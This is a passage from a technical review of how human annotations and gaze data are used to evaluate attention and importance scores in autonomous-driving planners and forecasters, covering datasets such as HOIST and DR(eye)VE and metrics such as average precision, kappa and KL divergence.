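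Sachdeva, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) asked a broader question in *Rank2Tell*. Five annotators watched each of 116 clips of junctions and identified whatever the ego vehicle should be attentive to for safe driving, including traffic lights and signs. They graded each object's importance as low, medium or high, noted how the ego vehicle responded to it, and wrote a sentence explaining why it mattered. Several objects in one frame can all be "high", so the labels are grades and not a ranking, despite the dataset's name. The written reasons help to interpret the labels. For example, if an annotator marks a cyclist "because they may swerve", the label reflects a possible event, and a planner that ignores the cyclist for now has not necessarily made a mistake.

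Li, Chan and Chen define risk objects by what made a driver react, not by what annotators understand by "important". But this approach identifies a risk object only when the driver reacts, and someone still has to work out which object caused the reaction. *Towards Driver Behavior Understanding* (2026) continues this line of work with RAID, a dataset that pairs risky situations in everyday traffic with the driver's response. RAID also records whether pedestrians are paying attention, which may partly explain why a driver slows down for one pedestrian and not another.

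### One junction, four sets of labels

The table applies four of these questions to the junction scene. The answers are hypothetical examples of what a sensible annotator might give. The last question comes from Gupta and colleagues.

| Question | Departing car | Crossing car | Cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which road users affect your control decision? | no | yes | no |
| What needs your attention, and how much? | low | high | medium |
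| What made the driver stop? | no | yes | no |
| What would you watch out for if you took over now? | perhaps | yes | yes |

Suppose a planner's attention picks out the crossing car and the cyclist. The same planner then has a precision of 50 per cent on the first question and 100 per cent on the second. If the ego vehicle were about to turn across the cyclist's path, the cyclist would probably count under all four questions.

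Small changes in wording seem to matter less for scene ratings than for object labels, where they can switch an object's label between yes and no. De Winter and colleagues expect that asking about effort instead of risk would have given similar results. Driessen and colleagues found something like this with GPT-4V, whose answers about stress, difficulty and risk all correlated at about 0.7 with the human risk ratings. Its answers about particular features correlated less, at 0.42 for traffic density and 0.13 for the risk to pedestrians. Because these answers came from a model, they are only weak evidence of how people would respond.

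### How far raters agree

A model should not be expected to agree with people more than the people's own labels allow. For yes-or-no labels, simple percentage agreement is misleading because most objects are unimportant to everyone. Suppose two annotators each mark two of 20 objects and have one in common. They agree on 18 of the 20, or 90 per cent, although each of them found only half of what the other marked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

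κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each annotator marks objects at random with probability 0.1, they agree 0.1² + 0.9² = 82 per cent of the time. With an observed agreement of 0.90, κ is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

For Rank2Tell, Sachdeva and colleagues instead find each object's most common importance level and report the share of annotators who chose it. In one version of this analysis, at least 60 per cent of annotators agreed on 89 per cent of high-importance objects, 76 per cent of medium ones and 83 per cent of low ones. However, this version counts only the annotators who marked the object, so if one person marks a parked van as "low" and the other four ignore it, the van has 100 per cent agreement. That probably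 explains why complete agreement was most common for low-importance objects, at 67 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for high ones.

Across the dataset, the five annotators gave 48,701 importance grades to 15,372 objects, or about 3.2 per object. On average, each annotator therefore marked only about 63 per cent of the objects that at least one of them considered important. Given this disagreement, a planner whose attention worked exactly like a sixth annotator could not be expected to find a larger share of the combined list. A recall of 60 per cent would be about as good as a person's, even though it looks poor.

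Averaging over raters raises the limit. If the average of a very large group is the target, the correlation between two single raters in the study by de Winter and colleagues should be about 0.41², or 0.17. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives the reliability of an average over k raters as

Rₖ = 0.17k / (1 + 0.17(k − 1))

and the square root of Rₖ is the highest correlation that a perfect model of the large group's opinion could reach with that average. For halves of the size that de Winter and colleagues used, the formula gives a reliability of about 0.98, which matches what they measured.

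| Raters averaged | Highest correlation a perfect model could reach |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.90 |
| 650 | almost 1 |

De Winter and colleagues point out that earlier studies of perceived risk used between eight and 14 raters. If those raters were as noisy as De Winter's, a correlation of 0.75 would be close to the maximum possible. Trained annotators are probably less noisy, so their limit would be higher, but researchers can check this only by having several people label the same scenes. In the table, the formula with two features "outperformed" most individuals at predicting the average opinion, which does not mean it was better at recognising danger.

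Averaging ratings removes noise but not real differences between groups. People in Ukraine gave an average rating of 24 out of 100 and people in the United States gave 38, but they ranked the photographs in much the same order. American ratings correlated at 0.82 with those from Ukraine and Russia combined, compared with about 0.86 expected for random groups of the same sizes. Comparing how a planner and people rank objects is therefore safer than using a fixed cut-off for what counts as dangerous.

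### Whose judgement should count

New drivers have more than their share of crashes. Kotseruba and Tsotsos attribute this partly to weak visual scanning, a skill that driving school does not fully teach. If annotators with little driving experience also scan poorly, they will leave some objects unmarked because they did not notice them, and an unmarked object will be as ambiguous as a missing fixation. This is a reason to use experienced drivers as annotators, at least when the video is not paused.

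The evidence from ratings is less clear. In the study by de Winter and colleagues, average hazard ratings from people who drove less than once a month correlated at 0.96 with those from people who drove more often. But people who seldom drive now may have driven for decades, and raters can search a photograph for as long as they want. The result shows that, on average, the two groups largely agree about which scenes look risky, but it provides little evidence about who would have noticed the hazard in time.

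Experience could also make people mark less. Bazilinskyy and colleagues suggest that drivers in familiar surroundings may perceive more risk because they recognise hazards more readily, or less because they have become used to them. Sachdeva and colleagues report a strong link between years of driving and the importance levels that annotators chose, and a similar trend with age. In one of their scenes, two of the five annotators did not mark a pedestrian who was crossing the road. Sachdeva and colleagues suggest that experienced drivers may reserve high importance for objects very close by, in this case a truck. If so, giving experienced drivers more weight would lower the pedestrian's importance in the final label. It would be better to choose annotators by how early they respond to hazards in a separate test than by years of driving alone.

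### Hindsight, viewpoint and stakes

People rate a scene as riskier when they have seen it end in an accident. *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025) used videos of minor accidents involving automated vehicles. Viewers gave an average risk rating of 4.01 when the clip stopped 0.4 seconds before the accident and 4.61 when they saw the accident. The ratings depended more on how bad an accident would be than on how likely it was, so a planner trained to avoid likely collisions may disagree with people about an unlikely but severe one.

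To limit hindsight, Sachdeva and colleagues showed annotators only the four seconds before each frame. They criticise DRAMA, an earlier dataset, because its annotators had to watch the whole clip to label the ego vehicle's intention. Annotators should not see the planner's own output either. In the study of minor accidents, viewers rated an accident as both more likely and more dangerous when the clip displayed errors in the vehicle's computer vision. An annotator who has just seen an attention map that highlights the departing car may well mark that car.

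The view people are shown also affects their ratings. De Winter and colleagues suspect that the railway crossing looked dangerous partly because the narrow photograph hid what the driver had already checked. Sachdeva and colleagues joined the images from three cameras into a view 134 degrees wide and displayed the car's speed and intended direction. *Research on a Driver's Perceived Risk Prediction Model Considering Traffic Scene Interaction* (2025) used three screens with front, side and rear views. An overhead view, as in the data from Gupta and colleagues, shows even cars that a driver could not see behind a lorry. Testing a camera-based planner against labels made from that view would be unfair, but an object-level planner that receives a complete list of nearby objects has much the same information as the people looking from above.

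None of these remedies gives annotators a personal stake in their judgements. The online raters received 25 US cents for 100 photographs, and their mistakes could not cause a crash. Judgements made on the road are the obvious alternative. *NARRATE* (2026), an Australian dataset, contains explanations that people gave during a drive and others that they recalled afterwards while watching the video. Where both exist for the same moment, researchers can check which objects people mentioned only in hindsight. But road studies involve few people, and nobody can stage a near miss at a real junction. De Winter and colleagues describe a compromise in which eight drivers rode in an automated vehicle on a test track. The researchers inferred perceived risk from what the drivers said and whether they took back control.

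## Do object-level planners attend to the objects that people mark as important?

Attention gives every object in a scene a score, which is easy to compare with the objects that people mark as important. Gupta and colleagues did this for the original PlanT. Its attention matched people's marks far better than chance, but no better than ranking objects by their distance from the ego vehicle.

### Average precision

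Attention produces a ranking, whereas annotators say only yes or no. Average precision measures how close to the top of a ranking the marked objects come. Starting from the top, one stops at each marked object and works out what share of the objects so far are marked ones. The average precision is the mean of these shares:

AP = (1/M) Σ (number of marked objects in the top r) / r

where M is the number of marked objects and r runs over their ranks.

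Suppose the junction also contains a parked van and a lorry, and people marked the crossing car and the cyclist. The rankings are invented.

| Rank | By attention | By distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | crossing car (marked) | cyclist (marked) |
| 2 | departing car | crossing car (marked) |
| 3 | parked van | departing car |
| 4 | cyclist (marked) | parked van |
| 5 | lorry | lorry |

In the attention ranking, the share is 1/1 at the crossing car and 2/4 at the cyclist, so AP = (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. The distance ranking places both marked objects at the top, so its AP is (1/1 + 2/2) / 2 = 1.

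A score of 0.75 is only 0.16 above the average score from shuffling these five objects at random, which is 0.59. With two marked objects among 20, random shuffling would give an average of 0.22, so scores from datasets with busier or quieter scenes are not comparable.

The distance baseline is the more important comparison, because people mostly mark nearby objects. In *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022), labellers picked out the road users that would influence a human driver. These were 28.4 metres from the vehicle on average, compared with 49.4 metres for all road users. Any score that tends to be higher for nearby objects will therefore agree with people to some extent, even if the planner has learned nothing about who has right of way or who is about to brake. Agreement with people is interesting only when it exceeds what distance alone achieves.

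### How people marked the clips

Gupta and colleagues built a dataset called HOIST, for Human-annotated Object Importance in Simulated Traffic. They had a rule-based expert drive six CARLA routes, one from each of six towns, taken from Longest6, the benchmark on which Renz and colleagues tested PlanT. They cut the recordings into 13-second clips filmed from above. On a straight road, people nearly always mark the vehicles just ahead and just behind, so they limited the number of straight-road clips and included junctions, turns, lane changes and stops for pedestrians. This left 409 clips, or about an hour and a half of video.

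The annotators were 188 people from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. All said they held a US driving licence. Each watched 15 clips and, in the last frame of each, drew boxes around the vehicles and pedestrians they would watch out for if they took over at that point. Three easy practice rounds screened out anyone who had not understood the task.

At least five people marked each clip. Gupta and colleagues count an object as important if three or more people marked it, and as unimportant if at most one did. They don't score objects with exactly two votes, which removes many of the borderline cases and makes the task easier for every method. If the study kept everyone's work, 188 people with 15 clips each come to an average of almost seven annotators per clip, so three votes are not always a majority.

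Of the dataset's 642 important objects, 597 are vehicles and 45 are pedestrians. Only 8.8 per cent of the clips have no important object, while 44.9 per cent have one, 32.2 per cent two and 13.9 per cent three or more. When Gao and colleagues asked which road users affect the driver's control decision, annotators marked nothing in more than half of the frames. The question probably explains much of the difference, since drivers watch many things that don't change what they do, but the choice of clips also plays a part.

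### Attention against distance

Gupta and colleagues ranked the objects in HOIST by PlanT's attention score, by distance, and by their own method, which tests hypothetical changes to the scene. The table also gives each method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, at the cut-off where that score is highest.

| Ranking | AP, all objects | AP, vehicles only | Best F1, vehicles only |
|---|---|---|---|
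| All objects equally important | 0.159 | 0.151 | 0.265 |
| PlanT's attention | 0.572 | 0.577 | 0.598 |
| Distance | 0.630 | 0.614 | 0.593 |
| Gupta and colleagues' method | 0.710 | 0.688 | 0.697 |

PlanT's attention clearly carries some information about what people consider important. But distance scores higher on average precision, and for vehicles the F1 scores are nearly the same. The paper gives no margins of error, and clips from only six routes may resemble one another, so I would not conclude much from a gap of 0.037 for vehicles. It is safer to say that attention and distance perform about equally well than that attention does worse.

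The study also reports accuracy, which is of little use here because most objects are unimportant. A method that marked no objects as important would be right about 90 per cent of the time, while the three methods tested score between 92.7 and 94.8 per cent.

The table shows that attention is not an accurate proxy for what people mark, since it takes a whole neural network to compute and does no better than distance. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez nevertheless cite this study, along with the work by Renz and colleagues, as having shown that attention "can be an accurate proxy" for relevance in a safety-oriented sense.

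The driving test can give a different result because it depends only on the top-ranked vehicle, while average precision depends on the whole ranking. In that test, the rule-based expert drove far better when it saw PlanT's top-ranked vehicle than when it saw the nearest one. Suppose the nearest vehicle is following close behind and the second nearest is braking in front. The distance rule ranks the follower first, so the expert cannot see the braking car and may hit it. Most annotators would mark both cars, so the same ranking gets a perfect average precision.

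This also changes how to interpret one failure that Renz and colleagues show, in which attention is highest on a vehicle close behind and misses the relevant one. In HOIST, the high score for that rear vehicle would probably count as correct.

One could test whether attention reflects more than distance by taking pairs of vehicles at about the same distance in the same clip, only one of which people marked, and checking how often the marked one gets more attention. If this happened about half the time, attention would be little more than a noisy measure of distance. The example in which PlanT gives little attention to two nearer cars that are speeding away suggests that the rate would be higher.

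### Why attention might score no better

Gupta and colleagues blame PlanT's short planning horizon. PlanT predicts only four waypoints for the ego vehicle and only the next time step for other vehicles, which they say is why it gives high scores to just a few of the nearest objects. They add that PlanT does not consider how other vehicles might change their movement, so it can miss an object that would become important by swerving or braking.

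The first part of this explanation accounts for why attention resembles distance, but not for why it scores slightly lower. Nobody has tested whether changing the horizon changes the score in this comparison. One way would be to train PlanT to predict more waypoints and rank the same objects again. PlanT 2.0 plans two seconds ahead and covers a much larger area, so its score on HOIST would also be informative, but it differs from PlanT in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the horizon.

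Other possible explanations are that PlanT receives a single moment, whereas the annotators watched 13 seconds of driving, and that PlanT isn't told how fast the ego vehicle is going. *Supplementary Material for PlanT* (Renz, Chitta and colleagues, 2022) reports that adding the ego vehicle as a token, which would supply its speed, hardly changed the driving score (72.28 with it, 72.01 without). But speed matters more when judging danger, and annotators can see whether the ego vehicle is moving. A stopped car 20 metres ahead is urgent at 50 kilometres per hour but harmless if the ego vehicle is standing still.

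On the other hand, PlanT is given the route as input, and the paper's description of the annotators' instruction doesn't mention one. If the ego vehicle is about to turn right, annotators who don't know this may mark cars that matter only to a driver going straight.

PlanT also receives only vehicles within 30 metres, so a marked vehicle beyond that range cannot have an attention score. Gupta and colleagues do not say how they handled such vehicles. If they ranked them last, some of the shortfall would come from PlanT's input range rather than its attention.

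The average could also depend on whether the objects were ranked within each clip or in one list across all clips, which the paper does not say. PlanT's attention weights add up to the same total in every scene, so objects in a busy scene get smaller shares. Suppose a harmless car on a quiet road gets 20 per cent of the attention, and the most dangerous of 15 vehicles at a junction gets 15 per cent. The ranking may be perfect within each scene, but a combined list would put the harmless car first. Distances don't have this problem, because adding vehicles to a scene doesn't change how far away the others are. If the study used one list, 0.572 understates how well attention ranks objects within a scene.

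We also don't know how high a person would score, because Gupta and colleagues do not compare single annotators with the rest of the group. Calculating each annotator's F1 score against the others' votes would provide a human reference, and 0.6 might be closer to human performance than it looks.

### Removing objects matches people even less well

The method that beat distance has two parts, and their separate scores say more about attention than the combined score does.

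One part is a removal test on LAV, a driving model that uses lidar, which measures the surroundings with laser pulses. Gupta and colleagues delete the lidar points inside a vehicle's box and run LAV again. The removal score is the sum of the squared distances between the old and new positions of LAV's 20 planned waypoints. If deleting a car moved every waypoint by one metre, its score would be 20.

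The other part covers whether a vehicle could become dangerous. Gupta and colleagues alter its predicted path so that the vehicle stops hard, speeds up or cuts into the next lane at 45 degrees. They make the same changes to the ego vehicle's path, in case it has to make an emergency manoeuvre. A vehicle that comes within a set distance of the ego vehicle at the same waypoint gets a higher score the earlier that waypoint is.

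The method scales both scores to between 0 and 1 and gives each vehicle the larger one. It scores pedestrians by distance alone. Removing parts of the method gave the following results.

| Version | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.710 |
| Removal only | 0.466 |
| Hypothetical movements only | 0.621 |
| Full method without hard stops | 0.652 |
| Full method without speeding up | 0.701 |
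| Full method without lane changes | 0.565 |
| Full method without regard to how soon a collision would happen | 0.435 |

Removal alone scores 0.466, well below PlanT's attention at 0.572, but it is the only part of the method that measures what a planner responds to. The score rises to 0.710 when Gupta and colleagues add events that have not happened. Sudden lane changes contribute most, probably because people mark cars in the neighbouring lane that could cut in. A planner may reasonably not respond to such a car until it starts to move across. An explanation that reflected this accurately would give the car little weight and lose points on HOIST as a result.

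So a method can agree more with these labels while getting worse at identifying the objects that causally affect a planner. The size of the gap is less certain, because a better planner than LAV might have produced removal scores closer to people's marks. LAV ignores objects behind the ego vehicle, which would give vehicles following closely little or no removal score, although people tend to mark them. In one failure case, deleting a truck made LAV wrongly plan to slow down, so the truck looked important when it was not.

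The figures 0.466 and 0.572 come from different systems, because the removal test was run on LAV, not PlanT. They therefore do not show that PlanT's attention is closer to human judgement than PlanT's own responses are.

Running PlanT on the last frame of every clip, with and without each object, would settle this with little computation. Each scene would then have an attention ranking, a removal ranking and a set of human marks for the same objects. If the attention ranking were closer to the marks than to the removal ranking, attention would reflect something about danger that PlanT had learned but was not using for the plan at that moment. This could happen because PlanT's training also requires its vehicle tokens to help forecast where other vehicles will go.

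### A score for pedestrians that PlanT did not take as input

In the study, PlanT's attention has an average precision of 0.974 for pedestrians alone, almost as good as distance at 0.996. This is hard to explain, because the original PlanT had no pedestrians in its input. The pseudo-code in the supplement takes only vehicles and stretches of route, and Gerstenecker and colleagues write that the model ignored pedestrians.

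Gupta and colleagues do not explain how they obtained the pedestrians' scores. They cannot have given every pedestrian the same score, such as zero, because that would have produced an average precision of 0.600, the value in their table for treating all pedestrians as equally important. They may have trained a modified version of PlanT, or they may have entered each pedestrian as a very small vehicle, since the six numbers that describe a vehicle can also describe a person. In the second case, the model was processing objects unlike any in its training data, and its attention to them is weak evidence of how PlanT normally works.

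The pedestrian score would be weak evidence even without this problem. Three in five of the pedestrians in the test were important, so even a poor ranking scores well. The test was probably also very small, since all the accuracy figures for pedestrians are multiples of 2.5 per cent, which is consistent with a total of 40 pedestrians, 24 of them important. Ranking by distance also scores almost perfectly, so the pedestrians in HOIST are of almost no use for testing whether a planner understands anything beyond closeness. The vehicle-only figures are therefore the ones to use when judging PlanT's attention.

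### Models that respond to objects nobody marked

Human marks can also help test a model's responses. If people agree that a road user has no influence on the driving, deleting them should leave a good model's output unchanged. Roelofs and colleagues ran this test on motion forecasters, which are models that predict where vehicles will go over the next few seconds.

The labels cover 20-second recordings of real traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Five labellers viewed each recording in three dimensions and marked the cars, cyclists and pedestrians that were "causal" for the automated vehicle at any time. A road user was causal if its presence or likely actions would change a human driver's behaviour in any way. Labellers were told to mark any road user they were unsure about, and one labeller's mark was enough for it to count as causal. On average, 13 per cent of road users in a scene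 were causal.

This rule is almost the reverse of HOIST's, which counts an object with one vote as unimportant. About 24 per cent of the causal road users in the Waymo scenes had only one vote. Each rule suits its purpose, because Gupta and colleagues wanted to be confident about the objects they called important, whereas Roelofs and colleagues wanted to be confident that the ones they deleted did not matter.

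Each forecaster predicts six possible paths for the automated vehicle. Its error is the average distance between the vehicle's actual path and the closest of the six. Roelofs and colleagues deleted road users, ran the models again and recorded how much the error changed in each scene, whether up or down. The table averages these changes over six versions of three models.

| Road users deleted | Average change in error |
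|---|---|
| All that someone marked | 0.145 m |
| All that nobody marked | 0.131 m |
| Unmarked ones, but only as many as there were marked ones | 0.051 m |
| All that were stationary | 0.089 m |

Deleting every road user that nobody had marked changed the forecasting error by 25 to 38 per cent of its original size, depending on the model. For MultiPath++, the average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres, because decreases in 43 per cent of scenes offset much of the increase in others. The average size of the change, in either direction, was 0.141 metres per scene. The error changed very little in most scenes but a lot in a few, sometimes by several metres. In one scene, the model no longer predicted the right turn that the vehicle made.

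There are nearly seven unmarked road users for every marked one, so the third row compares deletions of equal numbers. Deleting unmarked road users had about a third of the effect of deleting marked ones. The models therefore respond most to the road users that people pick out, but they also respond to many others. Attention on an unmarked car might correctly reflect what the model is using, even though a comparison with human labels would count it as a mistake.

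Some of these responses may be more sensible than the labels imply. If the vehicle was behind a queue of five cars, labellers were expected to mark only the car directly ahead. But a driver who sees brake lights at the front of the queue may slow down before the car directly ahead does, so a model that uses the other four cars is not necessarily wrong.

But much of the sensitivity does seem to be a fault in the models. Roelofs and colleagues found that after the deletions, a forecaster sometimes predicted a turn off the middle of a straight road. They suspect it had been inferring where the road was from the other vehicles, although it also had a map. Scenes with most of the traffic missing may also have been unlike anything in training. When the team randomly dropped stationary road users while training one version of MultiPath++, the average change fell from 0.226 to 0.183 metres. The ordinary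 forecasting error also fell, from 0.900 to 0.819 metres, so the model had evidently not needed to rely so heavily on parked cars.

Forecasters differ from planners, even when they predict the automated vehicle's own path. They do not control the vehicle, and they output six possible paths, whereas a planner must produce a single plan. They may also have to predict whether the vehicle will turn, which makes clues from the surrounding traffic useful. PlanT is given its route, so it could be less sensitive to bystanders, and the percentages above should not be applied to it.

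Roelofs and colleagues measured what the models respond to and did not score their attention. Two of the three models, SceneTransformer and Wayformer, use attention, so the same labels could support a comparison like the one on HOIST, but with real traffic. The comparison would have to account for timing, because the labels cover 20 seconds. A pedestrian who matters only at the end is marked throughout, so a model that gives this pedestrian no weight at the start would seem to have missed an important road user. The comparison would also need the distance baseline, which is likely to be strong because the marked road users are, on average, 21 metres closer than road users in general.

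## Do camera-based driving models look where people look?

Researchers can produce a heat map over pixels from a camera-based model, and they usually compare it with recorded gaze. Four studies have done this for driving scenes. None tested a planner that controls a vehicle, and only one is known to have used attention weights. The studies found some similarity between model and human maps, but much of it could arise because both kinds of map concentrate on the middle of the road.

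### Measuring how similar two maps are

Let P be the model's map and Q the human gaze map, each scaled to add up to 1 over the pixels i. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, analysed eight measures, of which three are common in driving research:

CC = cov(P, Q) / (σ(P) σ(Q))

KL = Σᵢ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ / Pᵢ)

NSS = (1/N) Σₙ (P(fₙ) − μ(P)) / σ(P)

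CC is the ordinary correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the maps rise and fall together and 0 when they are unrelated. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same mismatch score as in the gaze-prediction experiments. It has no upper limit, and in practice a small constant prevents division by zero. NSS, the normalised scanpath saliency, uses the N fixated points fₙ instead of a blurred gaze map. It measures how many standard deviations (σ) the model's map is above its mean (μ) at those points, so 0 is chance level.

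KL rises more when a model misses something people looked at than when it marks something they did not. Suppose people divide their gaze equally between the road ahead and a crossing car, and the model assigns 0.99 of its map to the road and 0.01 to the car. KL is then 1.61. If people instead look at the road 99 per cent of the time and the model divides its map equally, KL is only 0.64. This suits gaze data, because a driver may have noticed an object without fixating it. CC treats the two errors alike, and NSS also falls when a model marks extra places.

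All three measure only how closely a model's map resembles where people looked, so a map can score well on all of them and still miss the one pedestrian who matters. Kotseruba and Tsotsos point out that driving research took its measures from studies of what catches the eye in a picture.

### Measuring how similar two rankings are

Some heat maps are too sparse to compare with gaze pixel by pixel. Researchers can instead add up each map within regions such as "vehicles" or "road", rank the regions, and compare the rankings with Kendall's τ:

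τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

C is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and D is the number in opposite orders. The example below has four regions and therefore six pairs.

| Rank | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | vehicles | pedestrians | vehicles |
| 2 | pedestrians | vehicles | pedestrians |
| 3 | road | road | sky |
| 4 | sky | sky | road |

Each model reverses one of the six pairs, so both have τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Model A's ranking differs from people's on what matters most and Model B's on what matters least, but both mistakes lower τ by the same amount. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ) / 2, which is often easier to interpret. For instance, a τ of 0.5 means that three in four pairs are in the same order.

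### The pull of the centre

People tend to look near the middle of a picture, and drivers tend to look towards the vanishing point. A fixed map centred on that area will match much of their gaze, whatever the scene contains. A useful comparison of a model's attention with human gaze therefore needs two reference scores, one for a fixed central map and one for another person's gaze.

Bylinskii and colleagues calculated both for 300 photographs, each of which 39 people had viewed for two seconds with no particular task.

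| Map used to predict people's gaze | CC | NSS | KL (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One other person's gaze | 0.53 | 1.65 | 6.19 |
| A fixed central blob | 0.38 | 0.92 | 1.24 |
| Gaze from a different photograph | 0.20 | 0.49 | 6.12 |
| A uniform map | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.09 |

On these photographs, a model with a CC of 0.45 would score about halfway between the central blob and one person's map. Without those two reference scores, we couldn't tell whether 0.45 was good or poor. On KL, even the uniform map scores better than one person's map, because that person's map is almost zero in many places where others looked, and KL penalises this heavily. A fair human score on KL requires pooling several people's maps or smoothing them more.

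The fixed map is a stronger baseline in driving, and it remained one when Palazzi and colleagues tested a later gaze-prediction network on DR(eye)VE. The network uses colour, motion and object categories. They compared it with two fixed maps and two existing networks, MLNet for still images and RMDN for video, which they retrained on the driving data. The last column covers only the "acting" frames, such as those during turns and overtaking.

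| Map | CC, all test frames | KL, all test frames | CC, acting frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred Gaussian blob | 0.40 | 2.16 | 0.26 |
| Average of all training gaze maps | 0.51 | 1.60 | 0.22 |
| MLNet | 0.44 | 2.00 | 0.32 |
| RMDN | 0.41 | 1.77 | 0.31 |
| Palazzi and colleagues' network | 0.56 | 1.40 | 0.41 |

Over all frames, both existing networks did worse than the average map, despite being trained on this task. RMDN had largely learned to reproduce that map, and its predictions differed from it by a KL divergence of only 0.11. The acting frames distinguish the methods much better.

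Whether a model beats the baseline also depends on which fixed map is used. A model with a CC of 0.45 would beat the Gaussian but lose to the average gaze map. *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (2025) finds that a simple Gaussian does not adequately describe the centre bias in many datasets, so the average map is the safer baseline.

The bias remains when researchers score objects instead of pixels. In BDD-A, where viewers watched clips of braking events, Rong and colleagues found that 74.2 per cent of the objects people looked at were in the central area. The best model they tested had an F1 score of 82.7 per cent inside that area and 44.0 per cent outside it. *From Scene to Object* shows examples in which FSDAM, a recent gaze predictor, still puts too much of its map near the centre when the hazard is elsewhere.

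A human reference score can't be calculated from DR(eye)VE, because only one driver experienced each moment. Palazzi and colleagues instead showed 50 people video clips that were blurred everywhere except where a gaze map had high values. The map came from the driver, the network or the training average, and people had to say whether the clip was based on a human driver's gaze. They were right in about 55 per cent of 250 judgements. This shows that the maps look plausible, but also that people are poor at telling a real gaze pattern from an artificial one, so it would be unwise to validate a planner's heat map by asking people whether it looks human.

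A single human reference score can also hide differences between people. *Humans vs. AI in Detecting Vehicles and Humans in Driving Scenarios* found that some people searched driving scenes in a focused way and others in an exploratory way. The focused group performed better, and the features it used were closer to those used by YOLOv5s, an object detector. The model's measured similarity to people would therefore depend on who took part.

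### Heat maps from a network that predicts steering

*Matching Representations of Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Eye Gaze for Human-Machine Interaction* (Hwu, Levy and colleagues, 2021) compares DR(eye)VE gaze with heat maps from a network that predicts steering and speed from one image. This is the closest of the four studies to a test of a planner, although the network never drove. The network has no attention weights. VGG16, a standard image-recognition network, turns the image into 512 features, and a final layer converts these into the steering and speed predictions. DR(eye)VE contains no steering data, so Hwu and colleagues estimated the car's movement from the change between successive frames.

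They made heat maps for three versions of the network with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back to the pixels. The first version had random weights throughout. The second used a VGG16 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with an untrained final layer. In the third, they also trained the final layer to predict the driving. They compared these with two methods that use no information about driving: spectral residual, which picks out unusual parts of an image, and DeepGaze II, which predicts where people look in photographs.

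The main measure was cosine similarity, the dot product of the two maps divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the two maps are proportional. The medians come from a filtered set of 56,266 frames.

| Heat map | Median cosine similarity to gaze |
|---|---|
| Spectral residual | 0.0062 |
| Network with random weights | 0.0091 |
| Network trained on ImageNet | 0.0111 |
| Network trained on ImageNet and driving | 0.0133 |
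| DeepGaze II | 0.0133 |

Similarity to human gaze rose as the network's training became more specific to driving, as Hwu and colleagues had predicted. The driving version was the only one of the five that matched gaze better when drivers were attentive than when they were not, by about 3 per cent. It emphasised traffic lights and vehicles more than the ImageNet version did.

The trend deserves little weight. The random network reaches 69 per cent of the driving network's score, so most of the similarity does not depend on anything the network learned. Training the ImageNet network to drive changed only its final layer, which has 1,026 parameters. That layer was random before this training, so the ImageNet heat maps explain a meaningless output. Hwu and colleagues suspect that the untrained layers caused the background noise in those maps.

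Cosine similarity also depends on how spread out a map is. A uniformly grey map would score about 0.035 against a single gaze blob of the width used in DR(eye)VE, which is well above every method in the table. A map that lit up a random tenth of the pixels would score about 0.011. Small differences between networks could therefore reflect how much of the image their heat maps cover, rather than whether they cover the right places. CC would avoid most of this problem because it subtracts each map's average.

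The second measure, Spearman's rank correlation, did not show the trend, and the random network scored higher than both trained ones. But the published values range from 802 to 1,578, and a correlation cannot exceed 1, so they must be on some other scale. Hwu and colleagues think ranks suit these heat maps badly because the maps consist of faint outlines spread over the image, while gaze is concentrated in a few spots.

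The study also lacks a fixed central map and a human reference score. Hwu and colleagues note that their driving network emphasised objects in plain view on the road, while pedestrians and bicycles were often at the edges. A network that only favoured the middle of the picture would emphasise vehicles in much the same way. Scoring the average gaze map on the same frames would have shown how much of the similarity is due to position.

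### Which attention map?

The study that did use attention weights is *Gaze-Informed Vision Transformers* (Koorathota, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2024). Its main aim was to train a model with gaze, but it first compared an ordinary vision transformer with people. The model sees one image from shortly before a turn and predicts whether the driver will go left or right, so it classifies human behaviour and does not plan. The images came from DR(eye)VE (728 frames) and from a virtual city where ten people drove through varying amounts of fog (6,006 frames).

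The transformer has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 attention maps for each image. Koorathota and colleagues used a dot product to measure how much each map overlapped with the gaze map. In the early layers, attention was spread widely and followed edges in the scene. It was more concentrated in the deeper layers, but its overlap with gaze declined after the fifth layer. The model's attention also covered more of the scene than people's gaze did. In thicker fog, people looked at fewer places for longer, while the model's attention spread more widely over the frame. The model's total attention hardly changed.

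Whether this model's attention matches human gaze therefore depends on which attention map is used. For the same image and prediction, a map from layer 4 could support one conclusion and a map from layer 12 another. Averaging all 144 maps would mix them, and picking the best match afterwards would be worse, because with so many maps, one is likely to resemble the gaze map by chance or because its head always favours the centre. A researcher making a claim about "the model's attention" should choose the layer and heads before seeing the gaze data.

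Koorathota and colleagues also average the attention weights over the image patches and leave out the CLS token. They follow the standard vision transformer, in which the prediction comes from that token. Their maps therefore show how patches exchange information with one another, not which patches the CLS token used for the prediction. As in PlanT, the CLS row of the attention matrix would have been the more obvious choice.

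Their accuracy figures say more about what the model needs. Each is an average over ten training runs.

| Model or rule | Correct, DR(eye)VE | Correct, virtual city |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 12 layers | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| Transformer with 5 layers | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| Transformer with 1 layer | 58.2% | 61.7% |
| 12 layers, only the area around the driver's gaze visible | 51.2% | 63.4% |
| 12 layers, the same mask moved and rotated at random | 48.4% | 52.9% |
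| Rule: the car turns towards the half that got more gaze | 50.5% | 64.7% |

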